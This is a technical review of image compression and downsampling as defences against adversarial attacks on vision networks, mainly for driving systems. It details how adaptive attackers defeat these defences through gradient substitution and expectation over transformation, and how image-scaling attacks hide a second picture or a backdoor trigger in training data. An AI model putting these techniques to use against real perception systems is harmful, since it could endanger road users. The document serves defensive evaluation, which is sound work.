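Here *x* is the picture, *d* the preprocessing and *p<sub>c</sub>* the probability of class *c*. The result lies between 0, for identical outputs, and 2, for complete disagreement. If it exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the picture as an attack.

Xu and colleagues state that squeezing works only if it undoes the attack on an attacked picture and hardly affects the network's predictions on a clean one. They squeezed pictures by rounding colours to fewer bits and by two kinds of smoothing, and they mention JPEG as a candidate for later work. By combining several squeezing methods, they detected 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of clean pictures. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports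 detecting 98.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

Detection has an advantage over purification because a system that detects an attack can respond cautiously, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a drone that returns to its base. A car can tolerate fewer false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, so a practical system would have to combine evidence over many frames. These figures also assume that the attacker is unaware of the check, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of the same attacks easily get past it.

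Mukta and colleagues propose this method for the networks on which purification failed. They write that on EfficientNetB0, preprocessing changes the output for clean pictures but leaves the output for attacked pictures "largely unchanged", and they present the gap between the two as a way to detect attacks. The gap averages 24 percentage points over 14 settings.

The argument is inconsistent with their own detection rule, which, like that of Xu and colleagues, flags an input when the output changes a lot. If clean pictures change a lot and attacked ones hardly at all, the rule will reject the clean pictures and accept the attacked ones. With the 5×5 median filter, 44.8% of clean pictures lost their correct label, so a detector that flagged every changed label would raise a false alarm on almost half of them. EfficientNetB0 fails both conditions for feature squeezing.

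Reversing the rule, so that it rejects pictures whose output stays the same, would not fix the proposal, because the study doesn't show that attacked outputs stay the same. Its success rate counts only pictures that return to the correct label. Suppose an attack changes a picture's label from lizard to rock crab, and JPEG compression then changes it to scorpion. This counts as a failure, even though δ could be close to its maximum of 2. To find out whether δ can distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones, the researchers would have to measure it on both and plot detections against false alarms. They list this validation as future work.

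## The view that they fail against an attacker who expects them

Most of purification's successes came against attackers who didn't know their images would be altered. *MissClick* (2026), a recent example, describes an attack on models that decide where to click on a computer screen. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against one model, and JPEG compression at quality 75 cut that to below 21%. But the attackers had not prepared for compression, and the paper doesn't claim that JPEG protects against attackers who do.

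The critics' argument is short. Preprocessing is a fixed function *S*, and anyone who knows it can treat it as one more layer of the network *N* behind it. The attacker then looks for the change δ that does the most damage after preprocessing:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(N(S(x+\delta))\big)$$

Here *L* measures the network's error, and no pixel may change by more than ε.

For area downsampling, no experiment is needed to see that this works. A pattern that is constant over each 6×6 square survives averaging at full strength, so the attacker can take any perturbation that fools the network on the small image and enlarge it to match. Measured by ε, shrinking therefore can't make the system harder to fool than the network already is on small images. (Pixels that are already almost black or white are a minor exception, because they have less room to move.)

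### Finding a gradient through JPEG

Attackers usually find δ by following a gradient, which measures how much the error grows when each pixel gets slightly brighter. They can still do this through resizing, since each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, but JPEG's rounding interferes. With a quantization step of 99, coefficients of 40 and 41 both decode to 0, so the slope is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. A change large enough to move a coefficient to the next step still works, so effective attacks remain, but the usual search misses them.

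One remedy is to replace rounding, during the search only, with a similar function that has a slope. Shin and Song did this in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017). A common choice is

$$r(t) = \operatorname{round}(t) + \big(t-\operatorname{round}(t)\big)^3$$

where *t* is the coefficient divided by its step. For the coefficient of 40, *t* is 0.40 and the slope is about 0.49. For a coefficient of 5, the slope is only 0.008. The gradient thus steers the search towards coefficients that are close to tipping over, where a small push achieves most. According to Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, attacks computed this way can survive compression and greatly reduce JPEG's value as a defence.

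Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a cruder method that needs no model of JPEG. The attacker runs the real codec on the current picture, feeds the result to the network and computes the gradient there. Because JPEG's output looks much like its input, the attacker applies this gradient directly to the uncompressed picture, as if the codec had changed nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds a picture that fools the network. The attacker must keep the codec in the forward pass, because removing it there too would mean ignoring the compression again.

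Athalye and colleagues tried this and related methods on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them had seemed strong because attackers couldn't use their gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The input transformations of Guo and colleagues were among the six. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and always produced the wrong label that the attackers had chosen. It changed the pictures by about 1% of their overall magnitude, the smallest change that Guo and colleagues had considered. Gradient substitution alone was enough to defeat both JPEG compression and the rounding of colours to fewer bits.

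The two defences whose claims held up use adversarial training rather than image preprocessing. They train the network on attacked images until it classifies them correctly.

### Attacking random resizing

Xie and colleagues (2018) built a defence on the randomness that Guo and colleagues had recommended. The defence enlarges a picture from 299×299 pixels to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack targeted a small fixed set of these combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered it computationally impossible to attack many more.

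It turned out to be fairly easy, because the attacker doesn't have to try every combination. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works well on average over a whole distribution *T* of transformations, and relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,L\big(N(t(x+\delta))\big) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla L\big(N(t(x+\delta))\big)$$

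At each step the attacker draws a few random resizings, averages their gradients and changes the picture in that direction. With changes of up to 8 grey levels, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the same defence from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten random draws.

*T* can also include distances, viewing angles and lighting, so an attacker who prints a pattern can optimise it over many camera positions and alignments with the pixel grid at once. A single pattern still has to work for all of them. Where the change that would help the attack differs between transformations, the gradients largely cancel.

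Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try to produce this cancellation. They place small filters in front of the network and train them so that their gradients point in different directions. They report 74% accuracy for a ResNet-v2 under a strong set of attacks that did not take the filters into account, compared with 14% for JPEG at quality 75, and they claim that the filters also resist gradient substitution and EOT. The comparison with JPEG needs some caution, because in their tests JPEG at quality 50 leaves only 45% accuracy on clean pictures, whereas in *SHIELD* the same quality lowered a closely related network's accuracy by about three percentage points.

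Feature squeezing raises an alarm when preprocessing an image changes the network's output. An attacker who expects this can optimise the image both to fool the network and to keep the wrong output much the same after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues examined this kind of defence in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (2017). Athalye and colleagues cite it for the finding that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. If so, combining several squeezers, as Xu and colleagues did, offers little protection against an attacker who plans for all of them.

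### Do learned codecs hold up?

A defence is robust on a given picture if no permitted change fools the network. An experiment can try only some of the permitted changes, so the accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true robustness, and a better attack may lower that accuracy. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence does not increase robustness if it only makes an attack slower, for example by making it take ten seconds instead of one.

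The main recent case for compression relies on learned codecs, neural networks trained to compress and restore images. Räber and colleagues compared two of them, ELIC and HiFiC, with JPEG at quality 25. They used five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, projected gradient descent (the iterative version with a random starting point), Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The first three could change each pixel by up to 12 grey levels, and the two iterative ones took ten steps. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy in per cent under the iterative gradient sign attack. An aware attacker computes the gradient through the codec.

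| Codec | No attack | 4 levels, unaware | 4 levels, aware | 8 levels, unaware | 8 levels, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | – | 4 | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 100 | 99 | 28 | 98 | 21 |
| ELIC | 98 | 98 | 54 | 98 | 28 |
| HiFiC | 98 | 97 | 38 | 96 | 20 |

According to the paper's abstract, the learned codecs "maintain substantial effectiveness" against attackers who can access the defence. That is arguable at 4 grey levels, but at 8, HiFiC does no better than JPEG, and all three codecs are close to the 10% accuracy that guessing would achieve. On a vision transformer, a different kind of network, accuracy at 8 levels falls to 20% with ELIC, 8% with HiFiC and 4% with JPEG. JPEG at this quality also keeps about five times as many bits per pixel as the learned codecs, so the comparison isn't like for like. In the most striking result, five rounds of JPEG in a row kept accuracy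 above 90% at 8 levels, even though the attacker followed the gradient through all five.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) question their earlier work in a second paper, *Keep It Real*, which reports shortcomings in the first evaluation and tests a wider range of codecs on the full set of ImageNet classes. They attribute the gains from repeated compression largely to gradient masking, in which the defence spoils the attacker's gradient without removing the weakness. An attack computed through fewer rounds of compression did much better.

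They also compared several ways of getting a gradient. The table shows ResNet50's percentage accuracy after a ten-step attack with changes of up to 4 grey levels. Hyperprior and CRDR are two other learned codecs, and the stand-in is a network trained to imitate the codec.

| Attacker's method | JPEG | Hyperprior | HiFiC | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
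| Ignores the codec | 65.7 | 48.8 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| Follows the gradient through the codec | 8.7 | 78.8 | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Pretends the codec does nothing | 18.7 | 10.9 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| Uses the gradient of a stand-in | 5.2 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior appears invulnerable to an attacker who differentiates through it, but it gives almost no protection against one who uses a stand-in. When the researchers replaced its gradient with random numbers, the attack did about as badly as before, so the real gradient carried no useful information. Testing only the attack in the third row would have made Hyperprior look like a nearly perfect defence.

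CRDR has a realism setting that makes the decoder fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, where compression has discarded the original. With high realism, accuracy at 4 grey levels was 36% after ten attack steps, 23% after 50, 21% after 100 and 19% after 400. A ten-step test therefore overstates the protection, but the decline levels off, which suggests that some of the protection is real. With low realism, accuracy after 400 steps was 8%, and with ordinary JPEG it was 0.26% (13 pictures out of 5,000).

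Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, provides the robustness. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The error surface the attacker has to search is about equally rough with high and low realism, so masking probably doesn't explain the difference between the two. But it is about six times as rough as without a codec, so masking may still account for part of the remaining 19%. At 8 grey levels, that figure falls to 6%. They also put CRDR in front of 11 networks that already had robust training, and accuracy fell in every case. Another concern for cars is that a codec that invents plausible detail may invent something that isn't on the road.

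### A patch on a robot's gripper

Defences do better in *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), which presents an attack with the same name as Guesmi and Shafique's defence. The attack targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The targeted models use flow matching, starting from random movements and refining them in ten steps. The attack places a 32×32-pixel patch over the gripper, covering about 2% of the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. The patch is optimised to disturb the first refinement step.

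Without a defence, the patch made the robot fail in 99.8% of the simulated tasks that it could otherwise do. An unoptimised random patch of the same size caused failure in only 3.7%, so the effect was not mainly due to covering part of the view. JPEG compression at quality 75 or above often left the attack effective. At about quality 50 and below, the attack's success rate fell to between 0 and 12% in three of the four groups of tasks. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it stayed at 16 to 21% even at quality 10. With compression but no patch, the robot's success rate remained between 71 and 100%, so compression had not made the tasks impossible.

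Tae and Lee then included JPEG in the optimisation of the patch, which raised the attack's success at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%. More than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked without compression still failed. Tae and Lee describe JPEG as a simple mitigation and not a general defence, which seems right.

This differs from JPEG's near-total failure in the classification tests, possibly for several reasons. Tae and Lee found a sharp threshold in how far the patch's colours must be allowed to move from their starting values. When the limit doubled from 5 to 10% of the full range, the attack went from almost no effect to 97% success. Compression may push many patches below that threshold. There was also only one adaptive test, at one quality setting, and a more persistent attacker might do better. The simulation did favour the attacker in one respect, because the patch's edges fall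 on multiples of eight pixels, which would rarely happen with a real sticker. If JPEG worked on the picture at that size, the patch filled exactly 16 compression blocks and shared none with the background.

### Attackers who can only ask for answers

All these adaptive attackers knew the network's weights. Many real attackers can only submit pictures and see the labels that come back, and preprocessing hinders them more. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much more in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. An attacker of this kind starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original, using the returned labels to locate the boundary between the two labels. A smaller final distance between the attacked picture and the original means a stronger attack.

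The table shows results for HopSkipJump, one of the best of these attacks, on a ResNet-18. The first three resizing rows are for images reduced from 1024×1024 to 224×224 pixels.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
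| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior (learned codec) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The paper's headline claim that preprocessing makes these attacks up to seven times less effective refers to this distance. With bilinear resizing, the unaware attacker had to change the picture about seven times as much. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel in 21, so if an attacker changes every pixel equally, most of the changes are discarded. Distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed, and √21 × 3.6 is 16.5, which explains the nearest-neighbour figure.

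Resizing loses most of its protective effect once the attacker knows the resizer. The attacker can run the attack on images already at the smaller size, then calculate the smallest full-size change that shrinks to the result. With JPEG and with 4-bit colour, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than against the network without preprocessing, which is consistent with how rounding works. The attacker's advantage mostly vanished when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label.

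An attacker can find out which preprocessing a system uses with relatively few queries. The attacker first makes a picture that sits right on the boundary between two labels, so that almost any disturbance changes the label. Then the attacker guesses a preprocessing step and alters the picture in a way that this step would erase. If the label never changes, the guess is probably right. On models hosted by Hugging Face, Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 50 queries to identify a common resizing, 70 for a JPEG quality and 632 on average for an arbitrary resizing. The attacks themselves took around 10,000 queries to level off. An attacker doesn't need to query openpilot to identify its preprocessing, because comma.ai publishes the code.

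An attacker who can't query the target can optimise an attack over several plausible preprocessing pipelines. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks built this way transferred better to face-recognition systems with unknown preprocessing, but were slightly weaker where the preprocessing was known.

An informed attacker recovers less than the abstract of *Preprocessors Matter!* suggests. Against Hyperprior, the informed attacker still needed more than four times the distance required for the bare network. Combinations were harder still. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a chain that shrinks a picture from 1024 to 256 pixels, crops it to 224 and compresses it at quality 60, which is closer to a camera pipeline than any single step. With a different attack, which had to produce a chosen wrong label, the distance was 19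 for the bare network, at most 30 for an informed attacker facing resizing alone, and 154 for an informed attacker facing the whole chain. An attacker who ignored the chain needed 283. Shrinking and compressing together therefore remain a real obstacle for an attacker limited to queries, though these figures provide little evidence about one who has the network's weights.

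## The view that they give attackers new openings

Both sides of the purification debate agree that preprocessing hinders attackers but disagree about how much. Other researchers argue that it can also create a weakness. Their case is strong for careless resizing, which lets an attacker craft an image that turns into a different one when resized, but much weaker for compression.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

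Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, made a picture of sheep that turned into a picture of a wolf when software resized it. The original measured 224×672 pixels and the target classifier takes 224×224, so the software shrank one side threefold. It used bilinear resampling, which at that factor reads only every third pixel along that side. The wolf was stored in those pixels, which left the others free to show the sheep.

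Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the method, now known as the image-scaling attack. The attacker chooses a full-size source image *S* and a small target image *T*, then looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the source shrink to the target:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

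The first expression adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. The condition allows each pixel of the shrunken image to differ from the target by at most ε, and every altered pixel must stay between 0 and 255.

The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the size of the network's input, not the network's weights or training data. The network correctly recognises a clear picture of the wrong thing, so adversarial training, which held up best against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, can't help.

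### Why a few pixels are enough

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to the unequal weight that resizers give to the pixels of the original image. When an image is shrunk sixfold in each dimension, nearest-neighbour resampling uses only one pixel in 36, and bilinear resampling without anti-aliasing uses only four. The attacker can leave the unused pixels unchanged, so the source image still looks normal.

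The smallest change can be calculated for a single new pixel. Suppose the resizer multiplies the old pixels by weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1, and the attacker wants to shift the new pixel by *D* grey levels. If neighbouring new pixels don't share any old ones, the smallest possible sum of squared changes is

$$\frac{D^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This sum is small when the weights are concentrated and large when they are spread evenly. The table applies the formula to a sixfold reduction and a shift of 100 grey levels. The last column gives the root-mean-square change over the 36 old pixels.

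| Resizing method | Old pixels read, out of 36 | Typical change needed (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 17 |
| Bicubic (OpenCV) | 16 | 23 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 33 |
| Area averaging | 36 | 100 |

With area averaging, the attacker has to change the whole square by as much as the new pixel, which makes the target plainly visible in the full-size image. Bicubic resampling uses more pixels than bilinear but concentrates its weight on the central four, so it is easier to attack at this factor. Sitawarin and colleagues found the same order of robustness when informed attackers targeted these resizers. The 2017 suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that bicubic resampling would be more robust now looks like poor advice.

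The reduction also has to be large. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an NVIDIA self-driving network that takes 200×66-pixel input, used with a camera that produces 1928×1208 images. If the whole frame were resized, each new pixel would replace about 176 old ones, and bilinear resampling would read only four of them. openpilot shrinks the narrow view from its 1344-pixel sensor by a factor of only about 1.25. A bilinear resizer would read practically every old pixel at that scale, leaving almost nowhere to hide a second image.

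### Anti-aliasing as a defence

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured how well anti-aliasing works. He paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random, hiding one of each pair at 299×299 pixels inside the other at 2000×2000. His method, which is simpler than the optimisation, copies each pixel of the hidden picture into the four pixels that TensorFlow's default bilinear resizer reads. The table shows how often the classifier Inception v3 named each picture correctly.

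| Input and resizing | Visible picture named | Hidden picture named |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, default resizing | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attack, default resizing | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| No attack, anti-aliasing | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attack, anti-aliasing | 82.1% | 0.3% |

With the default resizer, the classifier recognised the hidden pictures about as well as it normally recognises clean ones. Anti-aliasing reduced its accuracy on the hidden pictures to chance, and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points.

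A faint trace of the hidden picture remains after averaging. If the attacker changes four of the 36 pixels in a square by 100 grey levels each, the average shifts by about 11. Kim, Zheng and colleagues object to robust resizing partly for this reason in *Decamouflage* (2020). In Lohn's test, however, the trace lowered accuracy by only about three more points and almost never produced the label the attacker wanted.

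An attacker who gets the input size wrong also loses control of the result. Lohn passed the same attacked images to VGG16, which takes 224×224 pixels, and it almost never classified them as the hidden picture. The stray pixels still reduced its accuracy on the visible pictures from 71% to 34%, and anti-aliasing brought it back to 68%.

According to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default in 2020, while scikit-image applied anti-aliasing and Pillow was harder to attack. Engineers therefore need to check which resizer the finished car uses, because a network trained with a safe library could still receive images resized by a vulnerable one.

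### Detecting altered images

Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that it took place, which matters if the images are going into a training set. *Decamouflage* detects attacks by combining three checks. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to expose the hidden picture. The third looks for unusual peaks in the image's frequency spectrum.

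Kim and colleagues report that the combination classified 99.9% of images correctly when they knew the attack algorithm and 99.8% when they didn't. They consider it fast enough for live use because it took less than 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor. But a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the processor could not check every frame.

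Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, retested the checks separately and found some of them much weaker. Their own best methods rely on the attack altering pixels at regular intervals. When an image is reduced from 3840 to 640 pixels wide, the altered columns are six pixels apart, which produces peaks in the horizontal frequency spectrum at multiples of 640 cycles across the image. The defender knows the resizer, and so can look for peaks at those positions and ignore natural patterns elsewhere. The table gives average accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing scores 50%.

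| Detection method | Whole picture replaced | Only a small square added |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Distance from the expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Comparing small regions after filtering | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| *Decamouflage*: shrink, enlarge, compare (squared error) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| *Decamouflage*: darkest nearby pixel (structural similarity) | 85.2% | 49.8% |
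| *Decamouflage*: counting peaks | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Counting peaks fails because ordinary photographs can have several peaks. In the harder case, where the attacker adds only a small square, all three older checks do no better than guessing.

An attacker who knows about the peak search can defeat it. Adding false peaks cut the accuracy of the distance method to 62% for fully replaced pictures, while 99% of the attacks still worked. Weakening the real peaks also hid many attacks, but weakening them strongly damaged the hidden picture. Quiring and colleagues argue that the shrink-and-enlarge comparison should withstand such attackers, because enlarging an image preserves the content that shrinking revealed. They base this on how the resizing libraries work and did not test a new attack on the comparison. They recommend combining both kinds of detection with prevention.

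### What the attack needs in a car

An image-scaling attack requires control over individual pixels of the full-size frame, which a printed poster can't provide. For a sixfold reduction with nearest-neighbour resampling, the poster's altered dots would have to line up with every sixth pixel in both directions when seen through the camera lens of a moving car. If they shifted by one pixel, the resizer would miss them. Xiao and colleagues call an attack from the physical world "challenging but not impossible", but they don't demonstrate one.

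An attacker who controls the camera or its cable could alter the pixels to carry out a scaling attack, but could also send the target picture directly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the scaling attack is still preferable because it is more deceptive. That advantage is small while the car is driving, since nobody inspects each frame. It could matter afterwards if investigators reviewed a full-resolution recording, which would show an ordinary road even though the network had received a different image.

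Training images are a more natural target because people do check them. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used scaling attacks to hide a backdoor, a pattern that makes a trained network return a label chosen by the attacker. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256×256 pixels and altered some so that a black square appeared in the corner when the pictures shrank to 32×32. With 5% of the training images altered, the square almost always produced the chosen label. Hiding the square at full size did not make the backdoor less effective.

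They point out that such a pattern could later appear on a real road sign and work there without a scaling attack. They did not test this, but it is the most plausible route from image scaling to an attack in traffic. Their basic version also changes the labels of the altered images, which a careful reviewer might notice. Kim and colleagues describe a way to avoid this in face recognition, using a full-size image that matches its label but becomes a different picture when shrunk. A road version might use a correctly labelled speed-limit sign that becomes a stop sign with a yellow sticker when shrunk. The network would learn to associate the sticker with speed limits, and the attacker could then put one on a real stop sign.

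For this to work, the attacker must get images into the training set and know how the developers resize them. Random cropping or rescaling during training would disrupt the alignment, much as the wrong input size did in Lohn's test. JPEG compression is another obstacle if it is applied after the alteration. Brightening a single pixel by 100 grey levels changes each coefficient of its block by at most 25. At quality 50, more than half of the standard quantization steps for brightness are larger than 50, so in a smooth block JPEG would round the changes in those coefficients to zero.

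### Attacks through the image signal processor

Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, showed that a scaling attack can start from the raw sensor data, even though the ISP then mixes neighbouring pixels as it turns the sensor's colour mosaic into a picture. They altered the raw data so that the ISP's output looked normal at full size but shrank to a different picture. To find these alterations, they minimised a weighted sum of two errors, one between the normal and altered full-size pictures and the other between the shrunken picture and the target.

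They could calculate gradients directly for two simple ISPs. For OpenISP, which is more complex, they trained a stand-in network on pairs of raw and processed images and used its gradient instead. All 100 raw files they altered this way fooled the classifier after passing through the real OpenISP, with both nearest-neighbour and bicubic resizing. They also attacked the detector YOLOv5 with raw images that were shrunk from 2800×1800 pixels to 640×411, and report that it labelled all the attacked images as the targets.

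These results overstate how well the attack stays hidden. Li and Chen set a limit of 0.025 on the distortion of the raw data, but two of their five targets slightly exceeded it with OpenISP and bicubic resizing. They also tested only resizers already known to be vulnerable. Applying an averaging or median filter to the raw data reduced the attack's success to zero, although some filtered images no longer got their correct label either. They did not try area averaging in the resizer, which is an obvious defence.

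Li and Chen altered digital files, so their attack needs access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. If both are on one chip in the camera, an attacker would have to compromise the camera itself. If the ISP is in the car's main processor, the raw data may travel along a cable that an attacker could reach. The experiment shows that an ISP doesn't reliably block a scaling attack, but it doesn't give attackers a way to launch one from the roadside.

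### Does JPEG make later attacks stronger?

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression can make a classifier easier to attack. In their experiments, the attacker perturbs a picture after it has been compressed with JPEG. The perturbation changes ordinary pixels of the decoded picture, although they describe this as an attack on a compressed representation. Because the attacker acts after preprocessing, nothing removes the perturbation before it reaches the network.

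Their main example uses a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-100 pictures, which have 100 classes. They write that the ordinary fast gradient sign method reduces accuracy to 23.4%, while the same attack after JPEG reduces it to 8.5%. Their tables don't support that comparison. The main results put the ordinary attack at 10.0%, not 23.4%. A separate test at several perturbation sizes also shows a much smaller effect:

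| Change per pixel, as a share of the full range | Ordinary attack | Attack after JPEG | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 |

The headline probably compares perturbations of different sizes, since 23.4% is close to the result of the ordinary attack at 0.04, while 8.5% is the result after JPEG at 0.06. However, the main results list both 10.0% and 8.5% at a size of 0.03. Evans and colleagues also write that the gap grows with the size of the perturbation. It grows as a share of the remaining accuracy but shrinks in percentage points.

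The perturbations may not match on ImageNet either. Evans and colleagues describe their budgets as identical, but their listed default settings are 0.01 for the ordinary gradient sign attack and 0.02 for the version after JPEG. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 15.5% under the ordinary attack and 1.5% under the version after JPEG. The reported PSNR of the ordinary attack is 14.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 48 grey levels, but a setting of 0.01 should change each pixel by no more than about 2.5. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the ImageNet comparison is hard to interpret.

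Even the smaller differences on CIFAR-100 don't establish amplification, because JPEG also lowers accuracy without an attack. Evans and colleagues call this loss moderate but give no figure for it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they report the effect of JPEG alone, but at a default quality of 25, while their attacks use quality 55. In *SHIELD*, compression at quality 50 lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by about three percentage points. A similar loss on CIFAR-100 could account for most of the gap in the table. A fairer test would use the same quality throughout and count only the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after compression alone.

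Some results go against this view. On CIFAR-100, under the stronger attack, projected gradient descent, a ResNet-50 had 0.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.9% on compressed ones. The best support for amplification comes from six adversarially trained networks. Under the gradient sign attack, at a nominally equal budget of 8 grey levels, their accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower with JPEG than without it. This difference is larger than the gaps in the table, but again the paper gives no figure for JPEG alone.

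### Margins and the direction of the bound

The proposed explanation is reasonable but limited. A classifier's margin is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If compression removes useful detail, the margin may shrink, and a smaller perturbation may be enough to change the label. Evans and colleagues use the term "decision space reduction" for the resulting shrinkage of the region around an image where the label stays correct.

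Their mathematical argument for it has the inequality backwards. They use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change. Let *L<sub>f</sub>* be the limit for the classifier's margin and *L<sub>C</sub>* the limit for compression. If the margin after compression is *m*, a change of size *r* can reduce it by at most *L<sub>f</sub>L<sub>C</sub>r*. The label is therefore safe at least until

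$$r = \frac{m}{L_f L_C}$$

Proposition 1 in the paper states its formula as an upper bound on the robust radius, but the formula gives a lower bound. With a margin of 10 and a combined limit of 2, for example, no change smaller than 5 can alter the label. The true distance to another label could still be 50, because the margin may fall much more slowly than the limit allows. Compression could therefore reduce the lower bound without changing the true distance.

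JPEG also doesn't have a useful constant *L<sub>C</sub>*. With a quantization step of 99, raising a coefficient from 49.4 to 49.6 changes the decoded value from 0 to 99. An even smaller change across the threshold of 49.5 causes the same jump, so no finite *L<sub>C</sub>* is large enough. The proposition is also about changes made before compression, whereas the attack makes them afterwards.

The experiment meant to demonstrate shrinking margins has the same problem with order, because it applies the shift before JPEG, as in purification. Evans and colleagues took 100 images, shifted each by small amounts in two directions and compressed every shifted version. The share of versions with the correct label fell as compression became stronger. They chose images that the network classified correctly without compression, so some of the decline could come from JPEG damaging the images rather than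 from the shifts. The largest shift in either direction was equivalent to 1.6 grey levels per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR picture.

### Why the order matters

Evans and colleagues also compared JPEG compression before and after an attack on CIFAR-100. Without compression, the attack left the ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy. Compressing the pictures after the attack raised accuracy to 45.9%, whereas compressing them beforehand lowered it to 8.5%. Unequal perturbations probably exaggerate the gap between the last two figures, but its direction makes sense and is compatible with the successes of purification.

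JPEG compression at quality 50 rounds away a faint checkerboard that an attacker has already added to a grey block, but it can't remove one added afterwards. This explains much of the difference without assuming that compression has made the network more sensitive. The purification result also assumes that the attacker didn't prepare for JPEG. Early compression can help the defence if the system compresses again after the attack, as in the two-pass method of Liu and colleagues.

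In a car that compresses video at the camera and decodes it near the network, an attacker with access to the cable might alter the compressed stream. Evans and colleagues did not test this, and their perturbations would not fit directly into such a stream because JPEG stores coefficients only in whole steps. Coarse changes would still be easy to make. At quality 50, raising the first brightness coefficient by one step lightens an entire 8×8 block by two grey levels, and neither the decoder nor a later resizer would remove much of that change.

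## How much detection accuracy is lost

Downsampling and compression alter every frame, including the great majority that nobody has attacked, so a noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary roads counts against them however well they stop attacks. On driving images, mild compression lowers average precision by about half a point or less. Heavy compression and large reductions in size lower it far more, and the first objects the detector misses are usually small in the image, such as distant pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights.

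### Fewer pixels

Two recent papers compare detection accuracy at different input sizes. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) tested two sizes for detecting people unprotected by a car body, such as pedestrians and cyclists. *LRDDv3* (2026), which presents a dataset of distant drones, trained the detector YOLOv11m once at each of two sizes. The drone images test how well a current detector handles very small objects, although drones are not road users. The last column averages accuracy over stricter overlap thresholds as well as the usual 50%.

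| Objects | Input size (pixels) | mAP50 | mAP, stricter limits |
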